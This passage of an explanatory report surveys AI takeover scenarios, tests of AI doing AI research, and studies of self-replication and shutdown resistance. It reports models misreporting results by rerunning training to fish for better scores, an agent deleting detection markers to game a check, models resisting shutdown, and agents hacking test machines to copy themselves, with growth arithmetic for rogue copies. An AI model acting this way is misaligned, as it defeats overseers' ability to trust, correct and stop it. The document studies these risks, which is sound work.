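The heat would endanger people well before the thirteenth doubling. *An Adaptability Limit to Climate Change Due to Heat Stress* (Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber, 2010) estimated that about 7°C of warming would begin to create regions where a person could not survive outdoors in the worst heat, and that 11 or 12°C would extend these regions to where most people now live. If the climate responds to waste heat roughly as it does to greenhouse gases, the eighth doubling would lead to about 8°C of warming and the ninth to about 15°C, though the oceans would delay the full effect by years or decades.

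Boiling the oceans is much harder. Very moist air can radiate only around 300 watts per square metre into space, and if sunlight and waste heat together exceed that, the oceans keep evaporating. The eleventh doubling would probably exceed this limit, since it brings the total to about 320 watts per square metre. But evaporating all the water takes about 3.5 × 10²⁷ joules, and even after thirteen doublings the surplus heat would take roughly 800 years to do it.

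An AI that valued its own computing would have reason to stop before that point, or to move its industry into space, because computers also work worse in the heat and need cooling. Binder thinks fossil fuels are too limited for prolonged growth of this kind, fission plants take too long to build, and fusion is speculative. He expects the fastest-growing economy to run on sunlight, which changes the danger.

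### Competition for sunlight and land

Solar power mostly escapes the heat limit, because sunlight that falls on the ground turns into heat anyway. A panel only puts the energy to use first. (It does not escape altogether. Panels are darker than most of the land they would cover. If land absorbed 90% of the sunlight reaching it instead of about 75%, the Earth as a whole would take in several more watts per square metre.)

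Land area limits how much solar power the machines could collect. Binder calculates that his panels would yield about 6,000 TW if they covered all the land on Earth, or 40 watts per square metre of ground. Supplying present human energy use would take about 0.3% of the land. Supplying 1,000 TW would take a sixth of it, which might just fit into deserts. Fewer than three further doublings would cover all land, including farms and forests. At one doubling a year, that would take less than three years, so people would not be safe just because the machines had so far kept to the deserts.

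Material shortages might stop the build-out earlier. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 TW, and tin near 1,000 TW. Covering all the land would take about 5,300 million tonnes of copper, more than three times the world's estimated copper resources. Binder thinks seawater could supply the iodine, at a higher cost, and that other designs could do without caesium. Given years of engineering work, very capable AI systems could probably overcome most of these shortages.

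Plants would compete poorly with solar panels for sunlight. All the world's land plants together store energy at about 70 TW, and panels on the same ground would collect more than 80 times as much. Drexler's inedible foliage could be sheets of plastic film and would not need molecular machinery.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence able to build in space would not leave the Earth alone, even though doing so would sacrifice only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77, he points out, and billionaires do not give $77 to everyone who asks merely because they would never miss it. He also doubts that people could survive by trading with such a system. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything,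 but this does not guarantee that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land it lives on. Once there were cars, horses had nothing to offer that was worth their feed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally in *Resources for Chapter 5* that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

Physical calculations cannot settle whether a system would choose to spare the Earth. If doing so meant giving up only one part in two billion of its resources, a very small amount of concern for people would be enough to save them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore requires that concern to be practically zero. Developers train present systems on human writing and reward them for helping people, and it is hard to be confident that no effect of this training would survive. But a system confined to the Earth would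 have to give up a large part of its resources, and a faint concern might not be enough. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves open.

### Which life would go first

Which other species would die out along with humans depends on the cause. If an engineered disease killed every human, many other species would do better because farming and fishing would stop. Gases potent enough to make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people would also kill most large animals and plants.

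If solar panels spread over the land, forests and grassland would die first, followed by the insects, birds and mammals that live in them, and people would lose their crops. Life in the sea would last longer, because plankton, which carry out about half the world's photosynthesis, would still get sunlight as long as the water stayed uncovered.

Everywhere on Earth, heat would kill complex life before it killed the hardiest microbes. Few animals or plants can live for long above 50°C, but some microbes grow at 122°C, and others live in rock several kilometres down. Heat takes hundreds of thousands of years to travel through three kilometres of rock, so these deep microbes would survive long after any disaster at the surface. Sterilising the planet would therefore be much harder than destroying complex life. A machine economy would have no obvious reason to attempt it, since it would probably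 have no use for the places where deep microbes live.

### Why an AI might keep human industry going

For now, an AI system that killed humanity would not last long. It runs on chips that wear out, in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people do nearly all the work of making the chips and running the buildings. RAND researchers concluded that a sufficiently lethal pandemic would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure AI depends on. A system that planned ahead and aimed to keep operating, for any of the reasons behind instrumental convergence, would therefore try to keep power stations, mines and chip factories running and their workers alive.

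An AI system's dependence on human workers protects humanity only while it lasts. It also protects some people better than others, since a system might need engineers in a chip factory but not the people of a fishing village. The protection could end before robots had replaced every worker, because most of today's output goes to human consumption, and an industry that served only machines could stop producing it.

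AI's dependence on people could also end without any hostile act. If robots pay for themselves in six weeks, companies will build them for profit, and governments may want them for defence. A misaligned system could wait and be useful in the meantime. On Binder's figures, the wait would last several years after the arrival of AI that can do all human cognitive work, and people would still control the mines, ports and power supply during that time. A system that attacked too early would probably shut down within months as spare parts and electricity ran out, leaving the survivors to rebuild.

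## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Controlled tests can measure how much AI research AI systems can do. The designers of such a test choose in advance a task, a rule for scoring the result and a human performance to compare it with. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, describes a small example. An agent has to train a neural network on a single chip to recognise the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, with 94% accuracy, and the score is the training time. People had already put some effort into the same problem, so the agent has a record to beat. According to the post's title, Claude Fable 5 was state of the art ("SOTA") at both this task and specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

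An AI system can score low because of how the test is set up. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC, a reasoning benchmark, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after a change to the software that connects the model to the test. The official version of that software had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Comparisons with humans can also mislead if the people had less time or money than the agents.

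### Time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts every task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a logistic curve fitted to the results predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The curve has the form

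$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *t* is the task's length in human time and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *β* were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also hides how much success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work by a new employee than by someone who knows the project.

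In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold under the earlier trend of doubling every seven months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

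The trend is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the trend, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

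Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons took little improvement in ability, but the same isn't true of the recent growth, because above half an hour difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

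Measurement gets harder as models improve, because a test needs tasks that they fail. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this was soon too few. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human completion times for many of the longest tasks were also guessed, not measured. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. At the present rate, horizons would pass 32 hours within about a month of METR's November update.

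Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse on tasks that don't. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though METR reports progress on hard-to-score tasks too.

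AI agents' results on companies' own tasks are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that the horizons people extrapolate from METR's chart, at 80% reliability, are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because he estimated the METR figures from scores on a different index. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, so a gap of that size would not contradict it. The gap is, however, evidence against reading a horizon of 27 hours as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI. In November,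 Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Optimising and inventing

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still producing correct results. The new model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Mythos Preview's speedup was so large partly because the starting code contained a lot of waste. Engineers have presumably removed most such waste from the code that trains commercial models, so Mythos Preview would speed up that code much less.

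Another of Anthropic's tests left the choice of experiments to the agents. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people would have to do with systems more capable than themselves. The score is

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

The performance gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of this gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents that shared findings with one another recovered 97%.

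The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a week, but cost only $22 an hour, or $18,000 overall. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so part of the 97% may have come from features of the small-scale experiment.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a good next step. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. This shows that Claude's judgement improved in the months between the two models, but not that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic had picked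 moments when the human chose badly.

Epoch AI's results are much less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of chip time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. The figure fell to 15% after correcting for the slowdown and for gains that broke the rules. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

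Both models overstated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. The records show that they recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This works because training is partly random. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, so a useless method will appear to gain about 1.5 points. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

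In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published on, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work judged the two resulting papers and rejected both. The study came out of CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project, and its coauthors wrote down their predictions before the runs, according to MINT Research. Two papers are a very small sample, and people may be strict with a rival answer to their own question. But the result fits what the company Prime Intellect found when it gave agents a research task without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, and no run produced a fundamentally new method.

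### How both sets of results can be true

Agents do best when they can check quickly, and with few resources, whether a change has helped. An agent speeding up training code can try a change, time it, and keep it if the code is faster. Timing is fairly precise, and many speedups come from techniques that engineers already know. In Epoch's test, every experiment used scarce chip time, random variation could hide a small improvement, and the starting method already included the obvious ideas. An agent whose strength is making many small attempts loses most of its advantage under those conditions.

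A lack of original ideas is only part of the explanation. Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, but did not cite a source for the idea. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original method, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. So the models also had trouble implementing a known idea in a setting where failures are hard to diagnose.

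The scoring also differs. A timer measures only speed, whereas the authors who rejected the agents' papers could consider whether a finding was new, supported by the evidence and important. A model can therefore score very well on speed and still produce papers that an expert would reject. If people have to check every result because some are inflated, their time limits how much research the agents can usefully do, which is one of the bottlenecks in the growth models.

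How much this limits self-improvement depends on how much of AI progress needs new methods. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up research a great deal without ever having such an idea. But SDPO was a smaller advance than the transformer, one of many useful methods that researchers publish each year, and the models still fell far short of it. The optimisation results are good evidence that AI can take over a large part of the research, but only weak evidence that it can do all of it.

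Epoch's result may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than those from a year earlier would have. They plan to repeat the test, but each repeat will need a human method that the models have not seen.

### Systems that rewrite their own code

In all of these tests, the agents improve some program other than their own. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, applies its changes to itself. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and an ordinary program that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and has it rewrite its own program. The new version then attempts a set of coding problems. If it still works, it joins the archive and can be picked in later rounds. Keeping weaker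 versions helps because an unpromising change sometimes leads to a good one several rounds later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made of real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. The changes were mostly practical, such as adding better tools for viewing and editing files, or making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. Because the agents make these changes by writing code, an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself.

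But the language model inside the agent never changed, and neither did the tests or the procedure for choosing which agent to modify. That limits the possible gains, because better tools help a model use the ability it has, and once the tools are good, further changes to them add little. In terms of the growth models, this is a feedback loop that works but produces smaller gains over time. The final agent was roughly level with the best openly available agents that people had designed. Going much further would take a better model, which would require a training run.

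The system also showed how self-modification can go wrong. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded agents that stopped falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect these false claims.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to algorithms, tests them automatically and builds on the ones that work. One of its changes made a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. That calculation was only a small part of the training, so the total time fell by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it was speeding up the training of their successors, but a gain of 1% is far too small to sustain an acceleration.

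Some systems change the model's weights by training it on data it has produced. Yang and colleagues require that such a loop run without people correcting it and that each round build on the last. Deciding which of the model's outputs are worth learning from is difficult. The model can learn from its own successes when a program can verify the answer, as in coding or formal mathematics. If the model judges its own work instead, it may reinforce its mistakes, or its outputs may become increasingly alike.

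The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, concludes that AI systems doing AI research do not come close to showing a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He wrote this in October 2026, after OpenAI's AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and does not deny that AI can solve famous problems. He compares self-improving AI to attempts to create life in a laboratory. Chemists can make many of a cell's components, but reactions that succeed separately may fail together. In one experiment he cites, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield of lipids, the molecules that form cell membranes. He thinks self-improving AI faces the same problem of getting the parts to sustain one another.

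He is right that improving the parts is different from running the whole process, and no published test has shown an AI system doing that. The comparison with a cell is less convincing as a forecast. Nobody has assembled a cell from its chemical parts, but companies already run the whole process of building AI, with people connecting the parts. AI systems can take over one step at a time while the process keeps running.

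Klainerman also objects that present systems improve against goals that people supply, such as writing faster code, and he asks what the goal would be for discovering calculus or evolution. Epoch's test gives him some support, since the agents had a clear score to improve and still didn't find a good new method. But a system doesn't need to produce a scientific revolution to improve its successor, and a long series of ordinary improvements could be enough for premise 1. Klainerman expects major advances in AI to keep coming from people for the foreseeable future. The test results so far fit that expectation, but they would look much the same if AI were a year or two from making such advances itself.

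### Whether AI can do the safety research

If AI systems speed up the work of making AI more capable, safety research will need to speed up too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents at Anthropic could reduce ten measurable faults in small models with downloadable weights. The faults included deception and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

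This is the same kind of success as the speedup of training code, because someone had already identified each fault and found a way to score it. The results on small models may also fail to hold for large ones, as happened with the work on weak supervisors.

Choosing what to work on is harder for AI systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. The experts' labels are an imperfect standard, since people don't fully agree on them either.

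Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. These models are far better than their predecessors at coding and mathematics, but that progress has not improved their judgement of safety proposals. For now, a company could give agents a list of known faults and expect them to reduce many, but people would have to write the list. It would omit any fault that nobody had thought to measure, such as a system hiding its aims in a way the tests miss.

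## Controlled tests of self-copying and of obedience to shutdown

An AI system that runs in one place stops when somebody switches off its computers, but a copy on machines that its developer doesn't control would keep running. Whether operators can always stop an AI system depends on whether it can copy itself and whether it would interfere with a shutdown.

Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the law has hardly begun to deal with this. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. But many parties share control over an AI agent, so stopping its activity at one point may leave it running at another.

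In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. Computer worms have copied themselves between machines for decades, but unlike an ordinary worm, an AI system might work out how to use an unfamiliar machine, earn money to rent more machines, and change its behaviour when defenders respond.

### What a copy needs

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the British government body released in 2025, lists four things an agent would need to replicate in the real world:

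- its own weights, which it would have to get out of wherever the developer keeps them;
- computers on which it can install itself;
- money or computing power to run the new copies;
- continued access to those computers, without people finding the copies and taking back control.

Larger models are harder to copy. At one byte per weight, a model with 122 billion weights fills 122 gigabytes and takes 2.7 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A model with a trillion weights would take about 22 hours. In the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic.

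The hardware is expensive too. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen model with 122 billion weights, which ran on two H100s, a type of data-centre chip. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a copy has to earn $96 a day to cover the rent.

Small models avoid most of these problems. One with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and can be sent over the same connection in about five minutes. But small models are much less capable, and a replicator has to be small enough to hide and capable enough to do the work.

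### How fast copies could multiply

In 2024 METR published an analysis of "rogue replication" that treated AI agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct danger. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying on a large scale. Whether they would multiply depends on how fast they can pay for new copies and how fast defenders remove existing ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy clears $50 a day after paying for its hardware, and that a new copy costs $1,000 to set up. Each copy can then pay for another every 20 days, so the number doubles in that time. One copy becomes about 1,000 after ten doublings, or 200 days. (If the copies pooled their money they could buy new ones sooner, and a large group would double in about 14 days.)

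If defenders remove a fraction *f* of the copies in each 20-day period, the number changes from one period to the next by

$$N_{k+1}=2(1-f)\,N_k .$$

The population shrinks if defenders remove more than half of the copies each period. A population of 1,000 copies falls to about 107 after 200 days if they remove 60% per period, and grows to about 6,200 if they remove 40%.

Removing half the copies in 20 days means finding about 3.4% of them a day. If the number doubled every three days, defenders would have to find 21% a day to keep it from growing. They would also have to find every copy, since any copy left could start multiplying again.

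### Copying on request

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, could already copy themselves. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, used versions with about 70 billion weights each. They ran each model as an agent that could type commands into a computer, told it to replicate itself on that computer, and left it alone. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

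The Llama agent succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen agent in 9 of 10, and neither refused in any trial. Some trials took more than 30 steps, and the agents had to deal with unexpected errors. One failed trial ended when the agent, trying to clear a conflict between programs, shut down the model it was running on.

The set-up left out most of what makes replication hard. The agent's weights were in a folder it could read. The computer had eight data-centre chips, enough for two copies at once, so the agent didn't need money or a second machine. The team had earlier copied compressed versions between two computers on a local network. Nobody was trying to stop the agent, and it copied itself because the researchers told it to. In a further demonstration, a copy kept running after the original was shut down, but only because the researchers had added a program that instructed the agent to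 copy itself when somebody tried to stop it.

The study therefore tested whether a model could install a complicated piece of software, in this case itself. Replication requires that ability, and in late 2024 it was news that models of this size had it. But the result was not enough to justify the "red line" in the study's title.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) justifies testing the whole replication process at once on the grounds that earlier evaluations had tested only separate subtasks. An agent can pass every subtask and still fail to combine them. Three of the Llama agent's trials failed partly because it did not know how to replicate. In some cases it did not recognise that a copy needs a running model of its own.

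### RepliBench, step by step

RepliBench tests the steps of self-copying separately and makes several of them harder. Its 20 kinds of task run in a sealed environment with simulated outside services, such as payment systems. The 2025 results varied greatly from step to step.

Models were good at obtaining computing power. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, order machines of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed completely at bank-style identity checks. The Institute expected better image generators to change that soon.

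In controlled tests, the AI models could copy weights out of weakly protected systems but struggled against more realistic defences. They also had trouble setting up copies that would keep running and maintaining access to the machines afterwards.

The best model had better than even odds of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on 9 of 20 in their hardest versions. This is a generous measure. If the chance of success on one attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is

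$$1-(1-p)^{10},$$

which passes one half when *p* is only 6.7%. An agent that had to get four such steps right at the first attempt would manage it about once in 50,000 tries. It could often try again, but a rejected identity check or a failed theft of weights might also alert somebody.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on 11 of RepliBench's 20 kinds of task rose from less than 5% for the best model in early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. Models still did worst on the later steps. The Institute warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in reality, or that it would try.

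### Copying to other computers

Air and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Palisade Research, added a step missing from the Fudan study. Their agents had to break into another computer on a test network and set up a working copy there. The Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead.

The published rates leave out runs in which the model refused. Counting those runs as failures gives the last column.

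| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when it tried | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
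| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The targets were deliberately easy, each with a single weakness and no other defences, so the rates are weak evidence of how an agent would do against a well-run network. But every model in the table faced the same target, and Claude's success rate against it rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. An agent with time for ten attempts would produce 0.6 new copies on average at the first rate and about eight at the second. A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before defenders remove it, so an improvement of this size could turn a population that dies out into one that spreads, at least while easy targets last.

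In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself through a chain of three other machines after a single instruction. The machines were on three continents, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy had its own weights and did not depend on the previous copy.

More than half of GPT-5.4's runs ended in a refusal, which shows that training can be a real obstacle. The AI Security Institute notes that users can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from models with downloadable weights, so training is a weaker obstacle in those models.

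A model's score on replication tests now has less effect on whether Anthropic or OpenAI releases it, though this doesn't mean that the ability is harmless. Anthropic's safety framework originally listed replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

### Televisions and ovens

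Palisade's copies ran on data-centre chips, which are scarce and which their owners monitor closely. Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), asked whether a replicator could run on cheap household devices instead. They think small models may be months away from being able to do this. Such a replicator would spread slowly, taking days to double, but it would have no central point to switch off.

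In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of 9 kinds of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-weight model across 15 Android TV boxes and ran it at 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one). On a closed network of eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2, a much larger model with downloadable weights, installed a small model on all eight in four of five trials.

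*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), adds that the remaining trial reached seven devices. It also reports that installation succeeded 45% of the time at first, and up to 84% when each generation passed its notes on fixing errors to the next. If that holds more widely, copies could get better at copying without any change to their weights.

Critics replied that none of this was self-replication. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments showed no hacking or agency and that the researchers had designed the set-up to succeed, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success because the simulated devices required no login. GLM-5.2 was too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server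 throughout.

The separate server is the more serious limitation, because shutting it down would have ended the spread. It was needed because the model that did the copying was too large for the devices. A smaller model fitted on them but did not do the copying. Zhou and Freeman write that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate, though they call this a rough estimate. Saxton's experiment shows how unreliable the smallest models still are. He let a model with one billion weights control three devices in his house, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

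Even a successful replicator of this kind would have little computing power. At 0.39 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes and a 100,000-token job takes three days. QbitAI reports the researchers' estimate that two million hijacked boxes would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s. That could be enough for fraud or attacks on other computers, but it is far too little to train a competitive successor. Copies spread across people's homes could therefore be very hard to remove but unable to continue the self-improvement loop.

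### Copies inside an AI company

An agent inside an AI company would face fewer obstacles, because the weights and chips are already there and the company pays for the electricity. The agent would mainly need to start unauthorised work and keep it hidden.

METR has shifted its attention in this direction since 2024. In its *Progress Report* (2025), it announced regular assessments of the danger of losing control at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time. The first was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

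The podcaster Robert Wiblin summarises its conclusion as AI agents having the means, motive and opportunity for small rogue deployments, in which they run inside a company without the company's permission. The mundane motive he describes is that more computing power could help models cheat on very hard problems. They often look for ways to do this because training rewards them for convincing people that they have solved a problem. Such a deployment would fall far short of an escape, but it would have access to the machines on which companies build the next model.

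### Whether models let people switch them off

A model's obedience to shutdown matters when the model has access to the controls that would stop it, as a coding agent may have on the computer where it works. An operator who can cut the power from outside can stop the model whether or not it obeys.

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI models resist being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls their study the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, each learned that asking for the next problem would switch it off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

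The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Thorstad does not find the high rates surprising. The models had been told to complete a task and had been given no sign that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. On this reading, they faced two conflicting instructions and followed the one that seemed more important, without any wish to survive.

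If that is right, clearer instructions should remove the resistance. Palisade told Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and its rate of resistance fell only slightly, to 67%. It fell to 2% when the instruction took priority "over literally any other". Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with three leading models and told them exactly what they had to do to be shut down. All resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that they were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one.

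The last result is the best evidence for the rival reading. A model that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist once it knew it was about to be wiped. Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a wish to survive, however, and it fits the models' behaviour under the original instructions well, since a shutdown would have kept them from finishing the task. The theory doesn't explain why a sentence or two of clarification was enough to stop that behaviour. The simplest explanation is that these models also had a strong tendency to do what people wanted once they could tell what that was.

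This is reassuring about the models' motives but less so about operational control. People giving an urgent order may not know which wording will work, and Grok 4 usually ignored an instruction that most readers would find clear. Perez also notes that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions. Developers generally intend those instructions to carry more authority than a user's message, so models that were simply weighing instructions by importance should have resisted less.

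Thorstad also points out that none of the models was doing anything harmful when the shutdown came, so the test doesn't show what a model would do if carrying on would cause a catastrophe. He adds that this was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance that remained after a plain instruction came from a single model. He warns that existing technical methods for making AI accept shutdown reduce its performance, so developers need to know how common resistance is before using them. These are reasons not to infer a general tendency to resist, but they don't justify assuming that later models will obey, since GPT-5 and Grok 4 are already several generations old.

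### Threats of replacement

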